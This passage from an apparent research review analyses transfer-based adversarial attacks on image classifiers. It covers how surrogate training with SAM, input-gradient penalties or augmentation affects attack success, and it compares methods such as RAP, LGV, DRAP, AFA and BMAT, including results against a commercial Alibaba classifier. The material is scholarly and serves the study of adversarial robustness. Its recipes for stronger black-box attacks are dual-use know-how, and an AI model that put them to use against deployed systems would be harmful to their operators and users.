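On CIFAR-10, the surrogates were ResNet-18s trained from scratch for 200 epochs, and the targets were a ResNet-50, a VGG16, an Inception v3 and a DenseNet-121. On ImageNette, the surrogates were ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s fine-tuned for 50 epochs, and the targets were a VGG16, a DenseNet-121, a MobileNetV2 and an Xception. Each setting had three surrogates, trained from different random seeds. The targets come from ordinary training unless noted otherwise.

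An attacker can compute smoothness (the average top eigenvalue of the input Hessian) from the surrogate alone, but needs the target's weights to compute gradient similarity. An attacker therefore can't use similarity to choose a surrogate, but a researcher can use it afterwards to explain why a surrogate worked.

The eigenvalue is an imperfect measure of the smoothness relevant to the attack. Halving a surrogate's loss everywhere would halve the eigenvalue, but PGD would produce the same images because it uses only the sign of each gradient component. The attack depends on how quickly the gradient changes direction, and hence on the curvature relative to the gradient's length. The theorem in the previous section divides by that length, but the measured average does not. A network that is merely more confident about its training images can therefore look smoother even if its gradient changes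 direction just as quickly.

### Adversarial training at increasing strength

Zhang and colleagues first asked why slight adversarial training improves a surrogate but stronger adversarial training makes it worse. They trained surrogates with seven limits on the Euclidean length of the change to each training image, from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette. On both datasets, the transfer rate rose and then fell as the limit increased.

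The top eigenvalue dropped steeply at the smallest limits and then levelled off, because the surrogates were already very smooth. Similarity to the targets fell gradually throughout. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small limit gives the attacker most of the available smoothness with little loss of similarity, and that a large limit reduces similarity further while adding almost no smoothness.

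The paper shows these results as curves but gives numbers for an attack on Alibaba's commercial image classifier. With ImageNette surrogates and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the transfer rate was 18.6% after ordinary training, 35.0% after adversarial training with a limit of 1, and 15.6% with a limit of 5. At 16/255, the three rates were 52.2%, 82.6% and 60.0%, so the surrogate trained with a limit of 5 now did better than the ordinary one. In the main experiments, the best limit varied with the budget and the dataset. One would expect this if smoothness matters more when the attack moves further from the original image.

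A simpler explanation for some of the decline at small budgets could be that attacks failed on the surrogate itself. On CIFAR-10, the largest training limit (1) is slightly longer than any perturbation that a budget of 4/255 allows (0.87), so the most strongly trained surrogates have learned to resist changes about as large as the attack's. An image that fails to fool the surrogate can't count as a transfer under Zhang and colleagues' definition. They say they kept the surrogates' accuracy and the attack's success against them at acceptable levels, but this doesn't rule out some failures.

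### Changes to the training data

Adversarial training is expected to increase smoothness because it penalizes input curvature. The loss of gradient similarity is harder to explain, but Zhang and colleagues propose that it comes from a shift in the training data. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and adversarial changes can push images out of it. As the limit on these changes grows, the surrogate trains more on images unlike any the target was trained on, and the two models' gradients become less similar.

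They did not measure how far the altered images lie from natural ones. Instead, they tested a broader version of the hypothesis, that any large enough shift in the training data lowers similarity to a target trained on the original data. They used four common methods of data augmentation, each at five strengths:

- Mixup blends two images, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportion.
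- CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match.
- Cutout masks a random region of the image and keeps the label.
- Label smoothing keeps the image but moves some of the label's probability to the wrong classes. At the strongest setting, the correct class gets 0.5 and the nine others share the rest.

The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10, with a VGG16 target and AutoAttack at 4/255. The accuracies and transfer rates are for each method's strongest setting, but the similarity figures may come from a different setting.

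| Surrogate training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Similarity to target | Transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 0.141 | 30.1 |
| Cutout | 95.8 | 0.103 | 22.3 |
| Label smoothing | 94.4 | 0.047 | 26.6 |
| CutMix | 95.9 | 0.036 | 10.4 |
| Mixup | 96.1 | 0.035 | 15.7 |

All four augmentation methods lowered similarity, and stronger augmentation generally lowered it further. The three that change labels lowered it far more than Cutout, which changes only the image. On ImageNette, Cutout had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those surrogates had already been trained on complete images from ImageNet, and that hiding parts of images during fine-tuning wasn't enough to undo this.

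Gradient similarity alone does not explain how well a surrogate transfers. Label smoothing produces a surrogate with about as little similarity as CutMix and Mixup do, but one that transfers much better, and better even than a Cutout surrogate with twice its similarity. Smoothness could explain this difference. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing made surrogates steadily smoother as its strength increased, while the other three methods mostly made them rougher. The explanation works less well on ImageNette. Label smoothing also increased smoothness there, but at its strongest setting the transfer rate to DenseNet-121 at 4/255 was 5.7%, the same as for CutMix and well below the 16.0% of ordinary training.

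Zhang and colleagues also measured pairs of networks trained with the same augmentation, again with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG16 target. These pairs should agree well if mismatched training data is the whole problem. Two Mixup networks had a similarity of 0.160, slightly more than the 0.141 of two ordinary networks, as expected. But two CutMix networks reached only 0.064, and two label-smoothing networks only 0.022. CutMix and label smoothing evidently make a network's gradients less like those of almost any other network, including one trained the same way, which mismatched data can't explain.

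The matched pairs also show that higher similarity did not always mean better transfer. Against a Mixup target, an ordinary surrogate had a similarity of 0.038, compared with 0.160 for a Mixup surrogate, yet its untargeted attacks succeeded more often (69.3% versus 54.4%). The Mixup surrogate's rougher loss surface may be responsible, and the strength of Mixup may have differed between the two experiments. In either case, an attacker who correctly guessed that the target used Mixup would have done better with the ordinary surrogate. The same was true of CutMix and label smoothing, but copying the target's training did help against Cutout and adversarially trained targets.

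Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022) found that combining mixing augmentation with labels from a teacher substantially improved transfer. The teacher is an already trained network whose output probabilities the surrogate learns to imitate. This result is consistent with the finding that altered labels cause most of the harm from mixing, because the teacher's probabilities replace the artificial mixed labels. Imitating another network may also make the surrogate's gradients more typical, regardless of the images used.

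### Surrogates trained on unaltered data

SAM and gradient penalties change the training objective but not the images or labels, so the data-shift hypothesis does not predict that they lower similarity. An attacker might therefore hope to gain smoothness without losing similarity. Zhang and colleagues tested two penalties on input gradients and compared them with SAM and with ER, the penalty on weight gradients.

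Input gradient regularization (IR) adds λ‖∇ₓℓ‖ to the loss ℓ at each image, where λ sets the strength. Input Jacobian regularization (JR) penalizes the gradients of the logits instead, which are the raw class scores z that the network turns into probabilities p. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the two are related by

∇ₓℓ = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇ₓzᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Small logit gradients therefore guarantee a small loss gradient, as Zhang and colleagues prove. The reverse does not hold, because the loss gradient also vanishes when the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1. A network can satisfy IR partly by becoming more confident, but JR requires the scores themselves to change slowly with the image.

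Each method was trained at five strengths, all low enough to keep accuracy above 90%. Input regularization (IR) and JR produced much smoother surrogates than SAM and ER, with little variation between seeds. IR still did not beat SAM in every case, so smoothness alone does not determine how well attacks transfer.

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, PGD attacks from SAM surrogates had transfer rates of 64% to 89%, depending on the target, compared with 42% to 71% for ordinary training. Across the four targets and three budgets, SAM beat IR in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons and all 12 targeted ones. It beat JR in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons but only 7 of 12 targeted ones.

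SAM's advantage is its greater gradient similarity to the targets. Ordinary training gave a similarity of 0.141 with an ordinary VGG16. SAM raised this by 0.055, JR by 0.044 and ER by 0.012, while IR lowered it by 0.002. SAM reduced the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients from about 82 to 79 degrees, so a short step along the surrogate's gradient moves 39% further along the target's.

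The next table sets these similarities beside transfer rates to VGG16 on both datasets. The attack is again AutoAttack.

| Surrogate training | Similarity, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (%) | ImageNette, 4/255 (%) | ImageNette, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 30.1 | 54.5 | 10.1 | 27.4 |
| IR | 0.139 | 45.3 | 82.4 | 19.1 | 60.7 |
| JR | 0.185 | 53.1 | 73.7 | 23.4 | 67.3 |
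| SAM | 0.196 | 53.4 | 83.4 | 22.6 | 55.5 |

IR provides the best evidence here that smoothness matters independently of similarity. Its surrogates are about as similar to the target as ordinary ones but much smoother, and on CIFAR-10 they transfer better by 15 points at 4/255 and 28 points at 8/255. The gain is larger at the larger budget, as expected from the theory. The test is not perfectly controlled, because IR may also have changed something that neither measure captures.

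SAM's advantage disappeared on ImageNette, where IR beat SAM in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons and JR did so in all 12. The gaps were large for some targets. In PGD attacks on MobileNetV2 at 8/255, for example, SAM reached 42.3%, IR 65.2% and JR 67.6%. IR's results varied a good deal between seeds, with an error bar of 16.4 points for this target, compared with 3.6 for JR.

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the ranking reverses. The two experiments differ in image size, surrogate architecture and training procedure, any of which could be responsible. SAM may help less in fine-tuning because the weights have already been trained on ImageNet. The strength of SAM relative to the other methods may also differ between the datasets, because Zhang and colleagues selected one setting per method from a coarse grid. The reversal shows that an attacker can't rank training methods by smoothness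 alone, or assume that a ranking from one dataset will hold on another.

### Alignment with many kinds of network

An attacker doesn't know how the target was trained, so Zhang and colleagues also measured similarity to VGG16 networks trained with Cutout, CutMix, Mixup, label smoothing and slight adversarial training. SAM raised similarity to all of them. The increase was 0.057 for the Cutout target and 0.058 for the adversarially trained one, but only 0.007 for CutMix and 0.006 for label smoothing. JR also raised similarity to every target, and its increase of 0.072 for the adversarially trained network was larger than SAM's.

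The smallest of these differences mean little without error bars. Their consistent direction is more convincing, especially since a second set of measurements supports it. Zhang and colleagues compared surrogates that had the same architecture but different training methods. Only SAM produced gradients that were more similar to every other method's than the gradients from ordinary training were. The gradients from IR, JR and adversarial training were particularly similar to one another, which makes sense because all three methods act directly on the input gradient.

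They suggest that an attacker could use such same-architecture comparisons to choose a training method without access to the target. They argue that because angles obey the triangle inequality, a surrogate close to many known networks should also be close to an unknown one. But at the angles in these experiments, the inequality barely constrains the angle between surrogate and target. If the surrogate's gradient is 80 degrees from a known network's, and that network's is 80 degrees from the target's, the angle between surrogate and target could be anything from 0 to 160 degrees. The measurements on VGG16 support the approach much better than this geometric argument does.

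### Regressions across surrogates

Zhang and colleagues regressed transfer rates on smoothness and similarity, running a separate regression for each target and budget with the surrogates as data points. Together, the two measures explained between 69% and 92% of the variance. Adding the surrogate's accuracy and the attack's success against the surrogate raised this by at most 5 percentage points.

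The table gives results for the two targets that appear in both datasets. The correlations run from −1 to 1, and a lower eigenvalue evidently counts as greater smoothness. The fifth column shows the squared correlation with similarity, which is the share of variance that similarity alone explains.

| Target | Budget | Correlation with similarity | Correlation with smoothness | Explained by similarity alone (%) | Explained by both (%) |
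|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 85 | 92 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 67 | 89 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 77 | 88 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 34 | 77 |
| VGG16, ImageNette | 4/255 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 75 | 85 |
| VGG16, ImageNette | 16/255 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 58 | 78 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNette | 4/255 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 74 | 82 |
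| DenseNet-121, ImageNette | 16/255 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 73 | 83 |

At 4/255, similarity accounts for most of the explained variance, and adding smoothness explains only another 6 to 12 percentage points across all eight targets. At 16/255, smoothness adds between 10 and 42 points, and on CIFAR-10 it correlates with transfer more strongly than similarity does for two of the four targets. In line with the theory, Zhang and colleagues argue that smoothness matters less near the clean image because the gradient has little room to change.

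The shift is much clearer on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNette, where similarity remains the stronger predictor for every target at every budget, and its correlation with transfer barely changes for DenseNet-121. Part of the shift on CIFAR-10 may be a ceiling effect. At 16/255, many surrogates fool the target nearly every time, so differences in similarity among them can no longer produce differences in transfer.

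The regressions are good evidence against accuracy as the main explanation, since its correlation with transfer was between −0.26 and 0.29. They also show that neither smoothness nor similarity is sufficient by itself. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates* similarly links better transfer, in theory, to flatness around the adversarial image, provided that the mismatch between surrogate and target is limited.

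But a correlation across training methods can't show that raising similarity would raise transfer. Each method changes many properties of a network at once, and any property that changes along with similarity would correlate with transfer too. None of these experiments changed similarity while holding everything else fixed. IR comes closest to changing smoothness alone.

The high percentages also overstate the support for the account, for two reasons. First, the surrogates are not independent data points, since many use the same method at different strengths or with different seeds. Second, a cluster of CutMix and Mixup surrogates with very low similarity and very low transfer can produce a strong correlation even if similarity is a poor predictor of which good surrogate is best. The choice that matters to an attacker is between SAM and JR, and a regression over all the methods may be a poor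 guide to that choice. A fairer test would fit the regression without one method and then predict that method's transfer rate.

Gradient similarity is also very close to transfer success, which it is meant to explain. The first step of an attack follows the surrogate's gradient, and similarity measures how closely that gradient agrees with the target's, so similarity and transfer success should correlate at small budgets. Saying that attacks from SAM surrogates transfer well because of gradient similarity therefore leaves open why training for flat weights should produce more widely shared gradients.

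### The missing measurements at a large radius

These similarity figures and transfer rates come from SAM surrogates trained with radii below the 0.3 to 0.4 that Gubri and colleagues recommend. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tried radii of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 and used 0.1 for their main results. On ImageNette they tried 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 and used 0.2. Their gradient-based explanation of SAM therefore comes from different models than the ones Gubri and colleagues used to establish the value of a large radius. Gubri and colleagues did not measure input smoothness or gradient similarity for any surrogate.

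Zhang and colleagues plot smoothness for all five radii on each dataset, but none of their figures shows how similarity changes with the radius. It is therefore unknown whether the extra transfer at a radius of 0.4 comes from greater similarity, greater smoothness or something else.

The mismatch is less serious on CIFAR-10 than it first appears. In Gubri and colleagues' sweep, a radius of 0.1 gave about nine tenths as much improvement over ordinary training as a radius of 0.4. If the ResNet-18 surrogates behave like their ResNet-50, the similarity figures describe most of SAM's benefit to an attacker on that dataset, leaving only the last few points unexplained.

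On ImageNette, a radius of 0.2 may have been too small to show what SAM can do. The fine-tuned surrogates kept an accuracy above 90% even at a radius of 3, whereas Gubri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 surrogates lost most of their transfer advantage above 0.7. The effect of a given radius evidently depends on the network. Input regularization outperformed SAM on ImageNette with SAM at the mildest of five settings, and a larger radius might have narrowed or widened the gap.

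Measuring similarity across the full range of radii would also test the data-shift hypothesis. SAM never alters the training images, so under that hypothesis a larger radius should not reduce similarity the way stronger adversarial training does. If similarity fell at radii of 0.8 and 1.0, where transfer drops sharply on CIFAR-10, that would show that strong regularization can reduce similarity without any change in the data. If it did not fall, the drop in transfer would need another explanation, such as poor accuracy.

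## Experiments that combine SAM with other methods

Penalties on input gradients make a surrogate smoother, and SAM brings the surrogate's gradients closer to the target's, so Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with both. Gubri and colleagues instead combined SAM with changes to the attack, running nine published attack methods on an ordinary surrogate and on one trained with large-radius SAM. Most of these combinations work better than either method alone, but a few add little or make the results worse.

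### SAM with an input penalty

Input gradient regularization (IR) adds λ‖∇ₓ ℓ‖ to the loss at each image, and input Jacobian regularization (JR) adds λ‖∇ₓ z‖, where z is the list of raw class scores. The norm in JR is the square root of the sum of squares of every score's derivative with respect to every pixel value. The most direct way to combine either penalty with SAM is to run SAM's two-gradient update on the penalized loss. Computing each of the two gradients then requires differentiating another gradient, so by a rough count training takes at least four times the computation of ordinary training.

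The table gives untargeted transfer rates on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, for ResNet-18 surrogates attacked with PGD.

| Surrogate training | ResNet-50 (%) | VGG16 (%) | Inception v3 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR | 62.3 | 55.6 | 56.5 | 63.7 |
| JR | 74.2 | 65.8 | 72.6 | 84.1 |
| SAM | 76.1 | 64.3 | 74.5 | 88.5 |
| SAM and IR | 64.7 | 58.2 | 58.4 | 65.4 |
| SAM and JR | 83.1 | 70.1 | 79.4 | 91.5 |

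Combining SAM with JR gives a transfer rate 3 to 7 points higher than the better of the two alone, against every target. Adding IR to SAM instead lowers the transfer rate by 6 to 23 points. The result is only about 2 points better than IR alone, so IR seems to cancel most of SAM's benefit.

Gradient similarity changed in the same way. Adding JR raised SAM's similarity to an ordinary VGG16 from 0.196 to 0.219, while adding IR lowered it to 0.153, not far above the level of ordinary training. Adding JR also raised SAM's similarity to all five VGG16 networks that Zhang and colleagues trained in other ways.

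IR does less harm as the budget grows, and at large enough budgets it helps. This is clearest in targeted attacks because they leave more room for improvement. The rates below are averages over the same four targets.

| Surrogate training | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.6 | 46.1 | 63.7 |
| IR | 24.4 | 68.5 | 88.9 |
| JR | 40.5 | 77.7 | 90.6 |
| SAM | 38.5 | 77.7 | 94.0 |
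| SAM and IR | 27.1 | 80.0 | 99.0 |
| SAM and JR | 47.2 | 87.0 | 98.6 |

SAM with IR is 11 points worse than SAM at 4/255 and 5 points better at 16/255, where its average is the highest by a small margin. This fits the earlier finding that smoothness matters more as the attack moves further from the original image. Zhang and colleagues present SAM with IR as an example of a superior surrogate, but an attacker limited to 4/255 on CIFAR-10 would do better with SAM alone. A weaker IR penalty might keep more of SAM's similarity, but the results cover the combination at only one strength.

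On ImageNette, SAM with IR and SAM with JR each beat both of their component methods in all 12 untargeted comparisons. Against MobileNetV2 at 8/255, SAM with IR reached 78.5%, which is 13 points more than IR alone and 36 more than SAM alone. SAM with JR reached 73.1% on the same test. Like IR alone, SAM with IR is sensitive to the random seed. Its error bar on this test is 9.5 points, compared with 1.1 for SAM alone, so an attacker who trains only one surrogate can't count on getting the average result.

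SAM with JR also does well when the target's training differs from the surrogate's. Against VGG16 targets trained with Cutout, CutMix, Mixup or label smoothing, its untargeted attacks succeeded 94% to 98% of the time, compared with 69% to 79% for an ordinary surrogate. Adversarially trained targets were harder to attack: against a VGG16 trained on images altered by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.05, SAM with JR succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for a surrogate with the same adversarial training as the target.

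Zhang and colleagues used radii of at most 0.2 on CIFAR-10, so these experiments don't show whether JR would add as much to large-radius SAM. JR may add less if the larger radius already provides some of the same smoothness.

### Nine attack methods on a SAM surrogate

Gubri and colleagues used ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNet and the same ten targets as in their main comparison. Of the nine methods they combined with SAM, some vary the surrogate during the attack, some vary the image before computing each gradient, and the rest change how the attack uses its gradients. The first row of the table gives the results of BIM without any of these methods, at a budget of 4/255.

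| Method | What it does | Ordinary surrogate (%) | Large-radius SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain BIM | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| Ghost networks (GN) | Randomly rescales the surrogate's shortcut connections at each step | 27.8 | 52.8 |
| Skip gradient method (SGM) | Gives more weight to gradients that flow through the shortcuts | 29.3 | 51.5 |
| Large geometric vicinity (LGV) | Attacks a set of weights collected during extra training | 53.5 | 54.7 |
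| Input diversity (DI) | Randomly resizes the image before most gradients | 47.0 | 72.5 |
| Scale invariance (SI) | Averages gradients over five copies of the image at different brightness | 26.9 | 56.7 |
| Variance tuning (VT) | Corrects each gradient with gradients from nearby images | 24.9 | 59.4 |
| Momentum (MI) | Adds a decaying sum of past gradients to the current one | 26.8 | 59.6 |
| Nesterov momentum (NI) | Looks ahead along the accumulated direction before taking a gradient | 22.3 | 46.5 |
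| Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) | Seeks an image whose neighbours also fool the surrogate | 26.2 | 56.2 |

The SAM surrogate gives a higher average with every method at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. At 4/255, the improvement is between 22 and 35 points for every method except LGV. DI with SAM is the best combination at all three budgets, reaching 42.0%, 72.5% and 86.9%, respectively.

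These comparisons show that SAM improves each attack. Comparing the last column with plain BIM's 48.8% shows whether each attack also improves on SAM alone. NI lowers SAM's rate by 2 points, although it raises the ordinary surrogate's by 4.5. GN and SGM add 10 to 12 points to the ordinary surrogate's rate but only 3 to 4 to the SAM surrogate's. Both methods rely on the shortcut connections of a ResNet to make the attack less specific to the surrogate, and SAM may already have much of that effect. Momentum and variance tuning add slightly more to the SAM surrogate's rate than to the ordinary one's.

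Adding DI to SAM raises the success rate by 24 points, and it helps most on targets that SAM surrogates otherwise struggle to fool. The rate rises from 37.9% with plain BIM to 87.5% against Inception v1, and from 20.5% to 64.2% against Inception v3. With plain BIM, slight adversarial training clearly beat SAM on both targets. But Gubri and colleagues tested the nine methods only on ordinary and SAM surrogates, and DI might help an adversarially trained surrogate just as much.

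An attacker can also do well without training a new surrogate. On an ordinary surrogate, DI comes within 2 points of the success rate of plain BIM on a SAM surrogate, and LGV exceeds that rate by 5 points. But SAM can be combined with DI, which gives a much higher rate than any method on the ordinary surrogate.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for momentum on CIFAR-10. Against ResNet-50 at 4/255, attacks with momentum succeeded 58.4% of the time with an ordinary surrogate and 82.3% with a SAM one. Adding input diversity raised the SAM figure slightly, to 84.4%. They also report that plain PGD on a surrogate trained with SAM and JR outperformed both of these improved attacks on an ordinary surrogate, so improving the surrogate helped more here than improving the attack.

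### Why LGV adds so little

Collecting LGV's ensemble from a SAM surrogate instead of an ordinary one raised the average success rate at 4/255 by only 1.2 points. The success rate fell against three of the ten targets, including the ResNet-50, where it dropped from 93.3% to 88.7%. At 2/255, the ensemble collected from the SAM surrogate had the same average success rate as the SAM surrogate alone, 25.2%.

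Gubri and colleagues suspect that SAM and LGV conflict. LGV trains for extra epochs with ordinary SGD at a high learning rate, and nothing in SGD keeps the weights in the kind of region that SAM found. They leave the obvious remedy, collecting the weights with SAM, to future work.

Zhang and colleagues tried that remedy on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate of 0.05. Against a ResNet-50 target at 4/255, a single SAM surrogate had an attack success rate of 76.8% in this run. The LGV ensemble built from it reached 70.8% when the extra training used SGD and 81.5% when it used SAM. The error bars for this target are 4 to 6 points, so the individual differences are uncertain, but SGD also lowered the rate and SAM also raised it against the other three targets.

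Their targeted attacks on DenseNet-121 at 4/255 separate the effect of the starting surrogate from that of the extra training.

| Starting surrogate | No extra training (%) | LGV with SGD (%) | LGV with SAM (%) | LGV with SAM and JR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 53.4 | 65.7 | 68.1 |
| SAM | 55.8 | 51.3 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| SAM and JR | 64.5 | 60.2 | 67.6 | 70.0 |

LGV with SGD improves the ordinary surrogate by 17 points and makes the other two worse. Afterwards, the ordinary surrogate and the one trained with SAM perform about equally well, as in the ImageNet averages. The surrogate trained with SAM and JR still leads by 7 to 9 points, so some of the benefit of its earlier training remains after the extra epochs.

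The table also suggests that attackers might be able to take a finished ordinary model and use SAM only for the last few epochs. An ordinary surrogate followed by LGV with SAM does at least as well here as a surrogate trained with SAM throughout and then given the same extra training, except in untargeted attacks against ResNet-50, where it does slightly worse (79.5% versus 81.5%). Zhang and colleagues tested this only on CIFAR-10. It would be more useful on ImageNet, where full SAM training takes a lot of compute and finished models are easy to download.

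They explain the results by saying that SAM finds a basin that is good for transfer, and that SGD at a high learning rate then carries the weights out of it. This is plausible, but neither study reports checking for a barrier between the SAM surrogate and the weights that LGV collected. SGD might instead move the weights to a sharper part of the same basin. In either case, attacking more models doesn't make up for using worse ones, since the single SAM surrogate in the table beats the ensemble collected with SGD from an ordinary surrogate, by 55.8% to 53.4%.

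### Flat weights and flat images

RAP looks for flatness in the image, while SAM looks for it in the weights. An ordinary attack only needs a high loss at the final image. RAP needs the loss to stay high throughout a small neighbourhood of that image:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ min over ‖n‖ ≤ εₙ of J(x + δ + n, y) ]

Here δ is the adversarial perturbation, n is the reverse perturbation that gives the method its name, and both norms limit the change to each pixel value separately. RAP solves the problem approximately, in much the same way as SAM:

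1. Starting from the current adversarial image, take several small steps that lower the loss, staying within εₙ. This gives the reverse perturbation n, which undoes the attack as far as it can.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the image with n added.
3. Return to the current adversarial image and use that gradient to raise the loss.

The reverse perturbation slows early progress, so the attack starts with plain steps and introduces it later. Gubri and colleagues introduced it at the tenth of 50 steps, took five inner steps each time, and set εₙ to two thirds of the budget.

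A linear approximation shows what RAP rewards. If the loss is nearly linear around the image, the worst reverse perturbation changes every pixel value by εₙ in the direction that lowers the loss. The lowest loss in the neighbourhood is then

J − εₙ · (sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components)

RAP therefore selects an image with a slightly lower loss if the gradient there is much smaller. In the earlier example, RAP with a neighbourhood of half a unit would select the broad peak over the narrow one. The lowest loss within half a unit of each peak equals the loss on a target whose surface has shifted by that distance, so RAP directly protects the image against a mismatch of that size.

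SAM changes the surface that the attack climbs, but the attack may still stop on a narrow peak of that surface. RAP can find the broadest peak on a given surrogate, but it can't make the surrogate's gradients agree better with the target's. Gubri and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why the two methods combine well. They say that SAM gives the surrogate more generic representations, and RAP keeps the adversarial image from overfitting to that surrogate.

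The gains from SAM and RAP are nearly additive. At 4/255, SAM alone raises the average by 31.0 points and RAP alone by 8.4. Adding both gains to the baseline gives 57.2%, and the measured rate for the combination is 56.2%. At 2/255, RAP adds 4.2 points to the ordinary surrogate and 4.9 to the SAM surrogate. At 8/255, it adds 7.4 and 5.7 points, respectively.

If flat weights help mainly by producing broad peaks in image space, as has been proposed, RAP should add little when the surrogate is trained with SAM. It adds nearly as much as on an ordinary surrogate, which suggests that SAM helps mostly in some other way, such as by improving gradient similarity. The test is indirect, since nobody measured how broad the peaks were. Momentum, which doesn't explicitly look for flat regions, also adds about as much on one surrogate as on the other. The nearly additive gains therefore show that SAM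 leaves room for a better attack, but not that flatness in weight space and flatness in image space are specially related.

RAP may also have been at a disadvantage in these experiments. Its average on the ordinary surrogate is slightly below momentum's, even though RAP needs six gradients per step and momentum needs only one. Other researchers have run RAP for 400 steps with ten inner steps each, instead of 50 steps with five.

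### Newer attacks that look for flat regions

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, partly by researchers who developed RAP, extends the method to many surrogates. The original RAP would use one reverse perturbation for all of them, found from their average loss. That perturbation is weak when the surrogates have different weaknesses, because the direction that most reduces the loss on one may do little on another. The new attack, called DRAP, gives each surrogate k its own:

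max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the average over k of [ min over ‖nₖ‖ ≤ εₙ of Jₖ(x + δ + nₖ, y) ]

Averaging over a large set of surrogates at every step would take too much computation, so DRAP goes through them one at a time.

DRAP's other innovation is its choice of surrogates. The theory behind it bounds an image's expected failure on unseen targets by three main quantities: the image's failure on the surrogates, the sharpness of the loss around the image, and the mismatch between surrogates and targets. A flat region is therefore not enough if the surrogates are all alike, so DRAP uses ordinary and adversarially trained versions of both convolutional and transformer-like networks. For each of these four kinds, it collects several sets of weights during SGD training, much as LGV does.

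DRAP achieved higher success rates than 23 earlier attacks in tests on CIFAR-10 and a set of ImageNet-style images from a 2017 competition. The paper does not include SAM-trained surrogates among the attacks whose objectives it compares with DRAP's, and DRAP uses SGD to produce its own surrogates. Zhang and colleagues found that LGV worked better when it collected weights with SAM instead of SGD, so switching to SAM might also improve DRAP.

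Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, return to a single surrogate and argue that earlier attacks measure flatness badly. (They are a different group from the one that combined SAM with input penalties.) They distinguish two measures over a neighbourhood of radius ξ around the adversarial image:

- Zeroth-order flatness is the largest fall in the loss anywhere in the neighbourhood. RAP tries to keep this small.
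- First-order flatness is ξ times the length of the largest gradient in the neighbourhood. An attack called PGN, which penalizes the gradient's norm, tries to keep this small.

The AFA paper argues that an attack that controls only the first-order measure can settle on a small flat patch surrounded by steep drops, which the paper calls deceptive flatness. AFA instead penalizes a weighted sum of both measures.

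Deceptive flatness shouldn't occur under the exact definitions. If distances are Euclidean, the loss can't fall by more than the distance moved times the largest gradient on the way, so an image with good first-order flatness must also have good zeroth-order flatness over the same neighbourhood. Deceptive flatness can occur in practice because an attack samples gradients at only a few nearby points and can miss the steep ones. Better sampling might therefore work as well as adding a second measure, and AFA also includes a new way to choose more varied points.

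AFA succeeded against six other convolutional networks 91.9% of the time on average, using an ordinary Inception v3 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. PGN, the strongest of the six earlier attacks in the comparison, reached 87.0%, and RAP reached 79.0%. AFA also did best against adversarially trained targets, with success rates of 51% to 76%.

It is less clear that these gains come from the two flatness measures. In an early version of AFA, the combined gradient could change sign during the attack, which lowered the success rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fixed this by adding the gradients from three neighbouring points to the update at full weight. The published settings weight the flatness terms at only about 0.002 each, so the update is close to a plain sum of gradients from four nearby points, averaged over 20 random samples. This averaging may explain most of the improvement. AFA also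 needs about 800 gradients per image, compared with 50 for BIM in Gubri and colleagues' experiments.

All six baselines are attack methods, and none uses a SAM-trained surrogate. AFA beats RAP by 13 points on ordinary surrogates, while switching to a SAM surrogate improved RAP by 30 points in Gubri and colleagues' experiments. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the budgets and targets differ, but they suggest that AFA would be worth running on a SAM surrogate.

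### Adapting the surrogate during the attack

Some recent attacks change the surrogate's weights while they alter the image, instead of fixing the weights beforehand. Adversarial weight tuning, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, is one of these. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, describe another, called BMAT. Its inner problem is

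max over δ, min over w of [ J_w(x + δ, y) + τ J_w(x, y) ]

where J_w is the loss of the surrogate with weights w, and τ controls how much the surrogate must keep its accuracy on the clean image. The attack raises the loss by changing the image, while the surrogate lowers it by changing its weights. This amounts to a few steps of adversarial training on the very images under attack. An image that still fools the surrogate after it has adapted presumably relies less on weaknesses peculiar to the original weights.

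SAM's ascent step shifts the weights to raise the training loss, while BMAT shifts them in the opposite direction. BMAT also restores the original weights before each new round, so the surrogate never drifts far from its starting point.

The adapted weights affect the final image only indirectly, mainly by improving the attack's starting point. BMAT uses the inner problem to learn an initial perturbation, evaluating each round's result by the loss on another available network. It then runs a standard iterative attack from that perturbation on the original surrogate.

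Liu and colleagues report a 26.2% gain in success rate on ImageNet, across ten targets and 16 base attacks, with a ResNet-50 surrogate. They also used an Inception v3 network to evaluate the initial perturbations. BMAT therefore uses two networks, while most of the base attacks use one, and part of the gain may come from the extra network.

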